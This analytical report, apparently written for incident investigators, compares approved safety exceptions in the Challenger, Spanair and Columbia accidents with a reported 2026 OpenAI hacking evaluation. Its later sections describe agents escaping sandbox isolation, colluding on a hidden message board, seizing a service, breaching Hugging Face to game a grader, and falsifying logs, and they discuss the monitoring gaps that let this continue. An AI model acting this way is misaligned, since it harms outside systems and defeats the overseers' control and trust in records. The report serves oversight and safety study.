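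GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, argues that current rules leave too much to chance. The public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own voluntary disclosures. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
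2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

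With the first two, the law would probably cover most of the 2026 evaluation incidents, including AISI's near miss if the rules also applied to outside evaluators.

The third may be the most useful for studying approved exceptions. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only over an 18-day window. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's related safeguards worked. That agreement excludes much of what an investigator would want to know about a switched-off filter, such as what was supposed to protect outsiders in its place.

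The main objection to wide reporting triggers is that regulators would receive more reports than they could use. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Near misses are especially hard to count. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs of one exercise, which could be counted as 19 near misses, 10, or one. A broad reading of NIST's "reasonably foreseeable" risk might even cover a test where nothing happened but the filters were off and internet access was open.

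The risk of a flood of reports is a good reason to sort them by severity, but a weaker reason to leave out near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. For example, a regulator could require a prompt report when an agent reaches an outside system and accept periodic summaries of everything else. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California still has to make. There is little sign of a flood so far. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

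### Candour and safe harbours

The other objection is that making reports mandatory may make them less honest. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The problem is probably worse when an exception was approved, because a full account identifies who approved it. A company's lawyers may prefer a report that blames a configuration error.

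One remedy is to keep incident reports confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised report on the incidents it receives, so the public won't learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check what they reported.

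A safe harbour goes further by limiting the legal consequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. In mid-November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The exact terms are uncertain because the source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is on a software company's news page and relies on an unnamed official.

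Even on that account, the relief is limited. It is advice that each federal agency would have to adopt, and an agency's restraint would not stop a lawsuit like California's. So an investigator shouldn't promise witnesses that a voluntary report protects them or their employer.

### How a database can misclassify the case

Incidents also end up in public databases, where a wrong label can remain after the investigation ends. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from news coverage. Its entry on Anthropic's cyber evaluations, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, includes an AI-generated explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident. The explanation attributes the harm to the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)".

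That confuses the models with the test environment, which was the misconfigured part. Anthropic did find fault with the models' conduct in September, but for reasons unrelated to misconfiguration. The entry also gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into systems.

The OECD's definition didn't require this choice, because "development" or "use" would also have qualified. The bigger problem is that the entry's categories cover the industry, the type of harm, the stakeholders affected and the system's task, but not whether someone had approved running the models without their usual safeguards. A researcher who counts malfunctions in the monitor may therefore include Anthropic's incidents, but one looking for approved exceptions has no category to search. The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

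If a reporting form has only one field for the cause, the investigator can choose the closest option and describe the exception in the free text, including who approved it and which safeguard was off. Keeping a copy of the submission also helps, since the stated cause may have to change, as Anthropic's explanation did between July and September.

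## Reconstructing how the exception was approved and renewed

Someone may have approved an exception years before it led to harm, and other people may have renewed it many times since. The last person to sign can often explain only why that renewal looked routine. An investigator has to start with the first request and work forwards to find out where the reasoning went wrong.

### What to collect

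| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The request | Who asked, when, and what they couldn't do without the exception |
| The risk argument | The reasons for accepting the risk, in the version the approver saw |
| The assumptions | Every fact the argument depends on, including any that nobody wrote down |
| The compensating safeguards | What each one had to catch, and any test showing that it could |
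| The approver's information and authority | The briefing papers, what they left out, and the rule that let this person approve |
| Each renewal | The date, the reasons, and any new evidence since the previous renewal |
| Growth in scope | Changes in the people, systems or conditions that the exception covered |

Approvers often see only a summary. The investigator needs both the summary and the analysis behind it, to see which conditions the summary left out. Growth in the exception's scope is probably the hardest change to find, because nobody may have asked for it. For example, a filter that testers switched off for one model may stay off for the next, more capable one.

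### Two exceptions for the Shuttle's booster seals

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers intended the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs two exceptions for these seals in enough detail to fill in most of the table above.

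NASA required most Shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure. By 1982, tests had convinced managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that the second ring could stop working once pressure inside the motor bent the joint. NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure and, in March 1983, waived the fail-safe rule for it.

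Some of the people who approved this waiver thought they were accepting a smaller risk than the one it described. Glynn Lunney, a Shuttle programme manager, expected both rings to work except when the parts of a joint fitted together badly, but the waiver doesn't mention this condition. Michael Weeks, who signed for NASA headquarters, relied on a review from 1980 and recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Two other officials said in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that the next Shuttle could fly about a week later, but Weeks denied this.

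The second exception began in the summer of 1985. Inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed and that hot gas had eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a *launch constraint*. Under a 1980 Marshall memo, this meant NASA had to solve the problem before the next launch, unless engineers had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight.

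Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, partly because a stronger leak test would now expose a first ring that couldn't seal, and partly because the second ring could survive more erosion than engineers expected to occur. The memo required a reason to think the problem wouldn't come back. The leak test was such a reason, but the margin for erosion was only a reason to tolerate the problem if it did. Nozzle seals eroded on four of those six flights.

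The constraint NASA waived, however, was on the nozzle joint, while the joint that destroyed Challenger was a field joint, between two booster segments. Marshall's tracking record for field joints listed no constraint, although another Marshall document described the constraint as covering all O-ring problems. Sally Ride, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked Mulloy why the two joints were treated differently, since an analysis that had failed for one was suspect for the other. Mulloy answered that erosion of a second ring was new and that engineers had seen it only in the nozzle.

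The records were misleading as well. In December 1985, Marshall asked its contractor, Morton Thiokol, to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recommended closing this one while a task force was still looking for a fix. He later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague said they rejected the recommendation, but the tracking staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Challenger therefore flew with no record of a constraint or a waiver. The error probably changed nothing, since Mulloy testified that he still considered the constraint in force and had in effect waived it again.

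Commission staff learned of the constraint only after the public hearings, when they followed up a reference in Thiokol's internal problem reports. So it's worth asking contractors for their own copies of everything.

Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, but NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the constraint to the next level of management. Marshall did not do so, and the Rogers Commission found that the two senior officials above Marshall, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Challenger is therefore a mixed case, even without considering the seal itself.

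### When each assumption stopped being true

For each assumption, the investigator should look for the earliest evidence against it, and establish when that evidence appeared and when the approver learned of it. A renewal between those dates suggests that information was not reaching the approver. If the approver renewed the exception after learning of the evidence, they should explain why.

Sometimes the records give only a range, from the last observation that fitted the assumption to the first that didn't. Some assumptions were false from the start. The Shuttle's joint, for example, never behaved as its designers expected, whereas the Ariane engineers' assumption about horizontal velocity held until the rocket changed.

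| Assumption about the seals | Early evidence against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure closes the joint and squeezes the rings | September 1977: a test shows the joint opening | Thiokol schedules no further tests of the question; a Marshall engineer calls leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" |
| The second ring is a reliable backup | January 1979: a Marshall memo cites tests that found it unsatisfactory | NASA waives the fail-safe rule in 1983, but managers keep relying on the second ring |
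| Hot gas does not reach the rings | November 1981: the first erosion in flight | The next flight's readiness review does not discuss it |
| A stronger leak test only makes the joint safer | April 1984: a Thiokol letter links it to erosion | NASA keeps the test and extends it to the nozzle joints |
| Cold does not matter | January 1985: serious damage after a launch at 53°F (12°C) | Temperature disappears from the briefing for top managers |
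| Erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches | June 1985: inspectors find 0.171 inches | Mulloy imposes the launch constraint, then waives it |

The leak test was a compensating safeguard that seems to have increased the risk. Technicians checked each joint by forcing air between the two rings. At higher pressure, the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged field joint seal. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of missions had one. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the test could cause the holes that led to erosion. Yet in August 1985, Thiokol advised that flying remained safe as long as every joint passed this test.

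The 0.090-inch limit had an unstated condition. Mulloy defended the figure as correct for a ring that seals, and the ring that eroded by 0.171 inches never sealed. A limit like this should go into the file with its condition, because an approver who sees only the number may mistake it for a worst case.

In February 1985, staff at Marshall prepared an 18-page briefing with a warning that cold made leaks past the first ring more likely. For the top-level review, they cut it to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. In June, Thiokol reported more alarming test results. At 100°F (38°C), a ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F (24°C), it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

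Investigators also need records of the times an exception was used without incident. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, and among those flights the damage showed no clear relation to temperature. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found that heat had damaged seals on three of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C).

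### An approval that may have hidden another fault

An exception can also remove the sign that something else is wrong. On 20 August 2008, the crew of Spanair Flight 5022 taxied out at Madrid, noticed an air temperature probe overheating, and turned back. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a mechanic checked the Minimum Equipment List, which states what an airline may leave out of service on a flight. Technicians disconnected the probe's heater and released the aircraft under the list. On the second attempt, the crew did not extend the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. The takeoff warning system should have sounded an alarm but did not. The aircraft stalled just after takeoff, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

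The heater was supposed to run only in the air and the warning system only on the ground. Both relied on the same relay, R2-5, to signal whether the aircraft was in flight. If the relay wrongly signalled "in flight" at the gate, the heater would come on and the warning system would be disabled. In that case, the hot probe was a sign that the warning system wasn't working, and disconnecting the heater removed that sign.

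The investigators did not establish this. An interim report, as quoted in La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*, said that the two faults "could be related" through the relay. Spain's accident investigation commission had the recovered relay analysed three times, but its final report, CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), concludes that the reason for the alarm's failure "could not be reliably established". *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, notes many earlier cases in the world fleet in which a failed alarm was linked to faults in the probe heating. The relay is therefore a plausible explanation, but an investigator shouldn't cite the crash as a proven case of a waiver masking a fault.

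The crew's omission is much better established. CIAIAC lists four points in the checklists where the pilots should have set or verified the flaps and slats and didn't. It also names the missing alarm as a contributing factor. (COPAC, Spain's professional association of pilots, disputes how CIAIAC's report leads readers to interpret its conclusions in its *Revisión Independiente* (2012), though COPAC is hardly neutral.) So this was a mixed case whatever the relay did.

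The mechanic could use the list to check whether the aircraft may fly without a probe heater, but not to find out why the heater was running at the wrong time. CIAIAC devotes part of its analysis to what "inoperative" means in the list. When an exception covers a faulty part, the file should show whether anyone looked for the cause of the fault, and what else shared that cause.

### The waivers behind Columbia

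Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the Shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank two missions earlier and dented the cover of an electronics box on a booster.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA approved the next flight. The tank project wanted to say that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. Officials at the readiness review insisted on calling it an "accepted risk", which at least acknowledged a risk. But the argument for flying was still that 112 flights had produced no dangerous damage. When foam hit Columbia on the following mission, engineers who wanted to call it dangerous would have had to contradict a decision many of them had just helped make.

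NASA was also flying with about 3,000 waivers for critical components. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than a third of them had gone ten years without a review. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that the newspaper Florida Today, evidently using a different method, counted 1,672 waivers for critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger launched.

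The age of the waivers is probably the more useful finding. A Board member told TIME that many waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. But an old waiver may rest on assumptions that nobody has checked since, and if it has no expiry date, nobody has to check them. Authority was also a problem, because the Shuttle programme ruled on requests to relax its own requirements. Warwick reported that Stephen Turcotte of the Board said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins".

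### Sincere mistake or knowing gamble

In a 1996 book on the Challenger decisions, the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that the engineers and managers were competent, worked through NASA's normal procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Each time a Shuttle returned with damaged seals, the damage looked more normal to them. In the rival account, managers were "amoral calculators" who knew the danger, weighed it against the schedule and chose to fly.

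Much of the record supports Vaughan. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself and gave technical reasons for waiving it, which someone concealing a known danger would be unlikely to do. Even Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who argued strongly against the final launch, told the Rogers Commission that he had had a "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances".

Evidence also supports the other account. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. The day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, but Thiokol's management then reversed the engineers' recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's Shuttle project manager, decided not to pass the concerns to the next level.

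Vaughan's account seems to explain the long series of waivers better than it explains the final night. The claim that everyone followed the rules needs qualifying, because Marshall never reported the constraint to higher management as NASA required. But the missing report doesn't show that anyone made a cynical calculation. The two accounts also overlap, because pressure to fly can influence what people sincerely believe. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

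To tell the accounts apart in a new case, an investigator needs to know what approvers believed when they signed, and private messages are often the best evidence of that. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, emailed a superior about the earlier argument for flying after foam loss: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The email doesn't prove that anyone thought so when NASA approved the flight, but it gives an investigator good reason to ask. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also notes that rejecting the argument would have delayed the next mission, whose launch Ham was due to help manage.

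### Normalization of deviance at AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories are prone to the same kind of drift. They identify four mechanisms from studies of past disasters and look for each one in AI development:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger. The paper points to competition between laboratories and between the United States and China.
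- *False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. AI developers may do this when a model passes its benchmarks and its release goes smoothly.
- *Structural secrecy* means that the division of labour and the reporting lines keep safety information away from the people who decide. Here the evidence is mainly the public resignations of safety researchers who said that their employers put products first.
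- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as regulators come to rely on the organisations they regulate. AI developers largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

The list is useful for questioning an approval file. For example, the one-page chart that left out temperature is an instance of structural secrecy. The paper is weaker as evidence about AI laboratories. It says that all four mechanisms are "observable in AI development today", but its evidence supports only its more cautious statement that it "cannot offer a smoking gun" and that resignations and policy changes are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. The paper also cites OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical, but a single incident can't show drift without a record of the approvals that came before it.

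The three historical cases are Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Only Challenger closely matches an approved exception that managers kept renewing. The Three Mile Island accident began with a stuck valve, and the paper emphasises informal workarounds in that case. In the 737 MAX crashes, faulty sensor data triggered software that pushed the nose down.

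All three also ended in disaster, so they can't show how often exceptions do harm. An organisation that granted similar waivers for decades without an accident would not have been included. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies from five industries, which found the same dynamics in every one. That makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to three famous accidents, but it doesn't give a rate of harm. To calculate one, researchers would need complete registers of exceptions, including the harmless ones. Until then, an investigator can use the four mechanisms to decide what to examine, but can't infer from them that an exception probably caused the harm.

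The paper suggests a partial test. Changes to a laboratory's safety policies should follow new safety information if the laboratory is learning, but competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance. The same test could work on a single exception if investigators compare its renewal dates with the dates of both kinds of event.

The UK AI Security Institute's decision to run agents without live monitoring may be an example of normalization of deviance in AI. The institute had made that decision for earlier generations of models, and it resembles an exception whose scope grew as the models improved. Before calling it normalization of deviance, an investigator would need the earlier approvals and any warnings the institute had when it made them.

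## Comparing the work that was planned with the work that was done

An approval file shows what the approvers expected people and machines to do under an exception, which can be quite different from what they then do. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability without the usual safeguards and relied on isolation to keep the models off the internet. By then, its models had been finding ways around that isolation for about six weeks, and one of the company's teams had seen some of this.

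### Where the distinction comes from

*Work as imagined* is the work that planners and rule-writers assume will happen, and *work as done* is the work that actually happens. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (2017), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel traces the idea to French ergonomics and a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge, although many people associate the terms with him. Early ergonomists found that they had to study both the work that procedures prescribe (*le travail prescrit*) and the work that people carry out (*le travail réalisé*).

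Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, because every plan relies on assumptions about the conditions in which the work will happen. People can easily close the gap between the plan and the work when they plan their own day, since they notice a mismatch and adjust. This is much harder when they plan for others, at a distance and with late or outdated information. Someone who approves an exception is nearly always planning for others.

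In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams compare planned work with actual work "without insisting that one is right and the other is wrong". Older work studies assumed that the plan was right and the practice was a less effective version of it. Investigators of approved exceptions should follow Hollnagel and Clay-Williams's approach, because the plan itself may have been wrong.

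Steven Shorrock, who writes about human factors, distinguishes two more varieties. *Work as prescribed* is what the procedures call for, and *work as disclosed* is what people say or write about the work. *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) quotes him as saying that the four varieties usually overlap, but not completely. For an exception, the waiver's text is work as prescribed, the approver's expectations are work as imagined, and interviews and postmortems are work as disclosed.

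Interviews and postmortems need particular care. In *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, Shorrock (2020) writes that people's accounts of work differ from the work itself because people may not know the work well, may struggle to explain technical details, or may fear the consequences of speaking. Logs are limited too, because analysts practically never study the activity itself, only stand-ins for it (Shorrock, 2020, *Proxies for work-as-done*).

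### The procedure

1. Write down the approver's picture of the work: what people and systems would do, what conditions they would meet, and what would stop them if something went wrong. Use documents from the time, and mark anything inferred.
2. Rebuild the real work from logs and interviews. Logs are usually better for what happened and when, and interviews for why. Ask about ordinary days as well as the day of the harm.
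3. List the gaps between the two, with the date each one first appeared and the people who knew about it.
4. For each gap, ask why the choices behind it made sense to the people who made them.

The last step is the easiest to do badly. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, calls human error "a judgment made in hindsight" about actions that made sense to the worker. Hollnagel similarly warns against explanations of the form "if only they had done X", which describe a past that did not happen. An investigator who writes "the staff should have stopped the test" still has to find out why they didn't.

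### What OpenAI planned

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its cyber classifiers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. To compensate, it isolated each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents were supposed to work alone.

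OpenAI deliberately made one exception to the isolation. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". An investigator would want to see a dated, written record of that understanding.

### What actually happened

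Agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the package service on 12 May, when one asked whether another had a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team observed an agent using this improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

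Agents kept using the service heavily for another week, until it went down late on 4 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Over the next two days OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and started a rebuilt copy. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

On 8 July agents got past the isolation again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests on 20 July, after a second security alert.

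The test ran with the classifiers off, as the exception specified. But the isolation failed, partly because of previously unknown flaws in the package software, and the models acted outside their task.

| What the planners expected | What happened | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in isolated runs cannot reach the internet | They reached it through the package service | 26 May |
| Each agent works alone | Agents shared notes, credentials and methods | 12 May |
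| The tasks have solutions | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | OpenAI's own results before the incident |
| Staff will notice a problem and stop the run | Staff noticed on 27 June and let the run continue | 27 June |
| The repairs of 5 and 6 July close the gap | Agents found another way out | 8 July |

Four of the five gaps were visible before the restart on 7 July, so the exception continued after the company already had much of the evidence against the assumptions behind it.

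### Why the choices may have made sense

What the internal team saw in May probably looked familiar. OpenAI says models often find unintended ways to score well in training, and that it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has observed. A team that sees another may treat it as a bug in a training task. OpenAI also concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, so it may have been unclear whom to tell.

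OpenAI reports the advice of 27 June but not the reasoning behind it. One plausible explanation is that the test was supposed to involve hacking. A security alert that would normally be alarming can look like an expected result during a hacking test, especially if the staff believe the sandbox is working. If so, the exception made a real warning harder to recognise. An investigator could check this by asking the on-call staff what they would have done about the same alert from an ordinary training run.

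In early July, the most visible problems were an outage and a security flaw. The responders dealt with both, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the package software. The repairs closed a route to outside addresses, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for one. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed after the rebuild, which may have suggested that the repairs had worked.

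OpenAI reports that the responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but also that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it or what the agents' messages meant. Both statements can be true if the June finding never got beyond the on-call staff. In that case, OpenAI learned about the message board at least twice before the restart, in late May and late June, and the information did not reach the people who needed it either time. Investigators would probably learn more from the handover records from those two dates than from the logs of the attack.

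OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of these early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". That is a fair judgement on the organisation, but it doesn't show whether any one person acted unreasonably given the information they had.

### The monitors that were missing

OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning and flagged worrying conduct. Before the incident, these systems covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

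The reason for the exception doesn't explain the lack of monitoring. There was a case for switching off a filter that blocks hacking, since it would spoil a measurement of hacking ability, but a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have changed what the models could do. OpenAI says it "did not extend" the missing safeguards to all internal evaluations, which sounds more like a gap in coverage than a decision. If nobody approved running the test unmonitored, the approved exception was narrower than what was actually done, and the investigator should record the two separately.

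OpenAI later estimated how much difference its safeguards would have made:

- With the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI tested.
- The reasoning monitors that OpenAI had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

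These estimates come from rerunning the test or replaying its records, which is better evidence than an opinion about what would have helped. But they come from OpenAI, whose safeguards are in question, and it calls the first two results preliminary. The phrase "can fall" may also describe a favourable case.

A hundredfold drop is also less reassuring when there are many agents. About 700 took part in the attack. If the reduction applied directly to that number, seven would remain, which might still be enough, since a single agent started the main message board. The effect could also be larger than a hundredfold, because a few scattered agents might never have formed a group.

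The third estimate is of when the monitors in place in late August, which OpenAI had expanded since July, would have sent an alert. An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the run continue. So monitoring might not have prevented the break-in without a clearer rule about when to stop a run.

### What the outside investigators added

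*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the company approved the restart on 7 July. The earliest agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC, and OpenAI's log shows agents on the public internet just after midnight. The repaired isolation had therefore lasted about three hours.

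Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues also give a more specific motive than OpenAI's technical report, which says the agents were looking for solutions online. Many agents had already worked out the answers the test asked for, but their instructions said they would fail unless they used one particular weakness in the target. They had read a public paper that led them to expect a grader to check this, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's grader did not check whether they had used the weakness.

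The agents also worked from an imagined version of the task. OpenAI confirms that in many cases they kept attacking for days after they had the right answer. The mismatch between the instructions and the grading therefore seems to have prolonged the attack, though correcting it would only have let the agents cheat sooner and with less effort. An investigator who listed only the gaps in the isolation would miss this mismatch.

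The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified some recorded actions or results. These falsifications were small and obvious tests. OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs, but an investigator would need to establish which ones, because the second step of the procedure depends on them.

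The outside report also has limits. Its authors spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the authors say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards, the events in May, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

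As a result, the outside report covers the agents' work in detail but includes little about the people's work. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, who talked about the agents' behaviour and the data. Information about the decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account, which is work as disclosed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside investigators to lead or review the deepest inquiries, with the ability to run the models and study their training data. That would help explain why the models behaved as they did, but investigators would also need to interview the on-call staff and read their messages to explain why the staff let the run continue.

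### A gap is not yet a cause

The most serious objection to this method is that all work, including work that goes well, has a gap between what was planned and what was done. Hollnagel agrees, writing that this difference "may or may not be problematic". In slides from the same year, Hollnagel (2017) says that people's adjustments are why work is safe and effective, and also why things sometimes go wrong. An investigator who looks for gaps after an accident will always find some, and would have found some even if the accident hadn't happened.

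For each gap between the work planned and the work done, investigators need to compare the incident with runs or days when the same gap existed and no harm followed. OpenAI's case allows several such comparisons.

The classifiers were off for all the ExploitGym agents, but only about 700 out of tens of thousands, a few percent at most, joined the attack. The exception may have been necessary for the harm, but it can't explain why only these agents attacked.

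The unsolved tasks separate the two groups much better. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. A plausible explanation is that an agent that can't succeed in the intended way has more reason to look for another. But agents with unsolved tasks may also have worked for longer, and OpenAI found that longer work made an agent more likely to use the message board, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

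The unsolved targets also aren't necessarily the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness, which is more than the 22% that no OpenAI model had solved. Models may have got correct answers to some impossible tasks by unintended means, because OpenAI's grader didn't check the method.

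Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Agents usually found the board while they were already looking for ways to cheat, so contact with the board does not fully explain that figure. Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left.

Investigators cannot make such a comparison for the missing monitors, because the monitors covered none of the runs in the incident. The evidence about monitoring comes from OpenAI's replay, which has the weaknesses described above. An investigator could reasonably report the unsolved tasks as a well-supported contributor, the message board as a likely one, and the lack of monitoring as a missed chance to intervene. How much that chance mattered depends on how the staff would have responded.

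### Leveson against Hollnagel

Hollnagel builds a broader theory of safety on the gap between planned and actual work. In *Safety-I*, as Hollnagel describes it, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and people investigate failures and try to bring work back into line with the plan. In *Safety-II*, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and people study how everyday work succeeds.

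Nancy Leveson rejects this contrast. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Safety-I bears very little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, she adds that engineers have always tried mainly to prevent accidents and that a purely reactive approach has never existed.

Leveson's second objection is that "goes right" is too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing toxic chemicals, so having more things go right does not mean that fewer go wrong. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's tests, because a run that returned a score looked successful even if the agents had spent part of it on the internet.

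Leveson also thinks people learn poorly from success, and blames most major accidents on the overconfidence it produces. The Shuttle's O-rings are an example. For Leveson, variation in how people work matters for safety only when it goes outside safe boundaries, so engineers should identify the hazards and design the system to stay safe even then.

Hollnagel's side answers some of this criticism. *The ironies of human factors* (Dekker, writing with Hollnagel, 2025) defends variability as an "indispensable asset", without which few of the usual safety solutions would work. In other words, procedures and automation succeed partly because people adapt them to conditions that the designers did not foresee. Investigators who see only the adaptation that went wrong may recommend stricter rules that also prevent useful adaptations. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues) presents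 Safety-I and Safety-II as two ways of managing safety, centralised control and guided adaptability. That contrast doesn't depend on anyone having practised the purely reactive Safety-I that Leveson says never existed.

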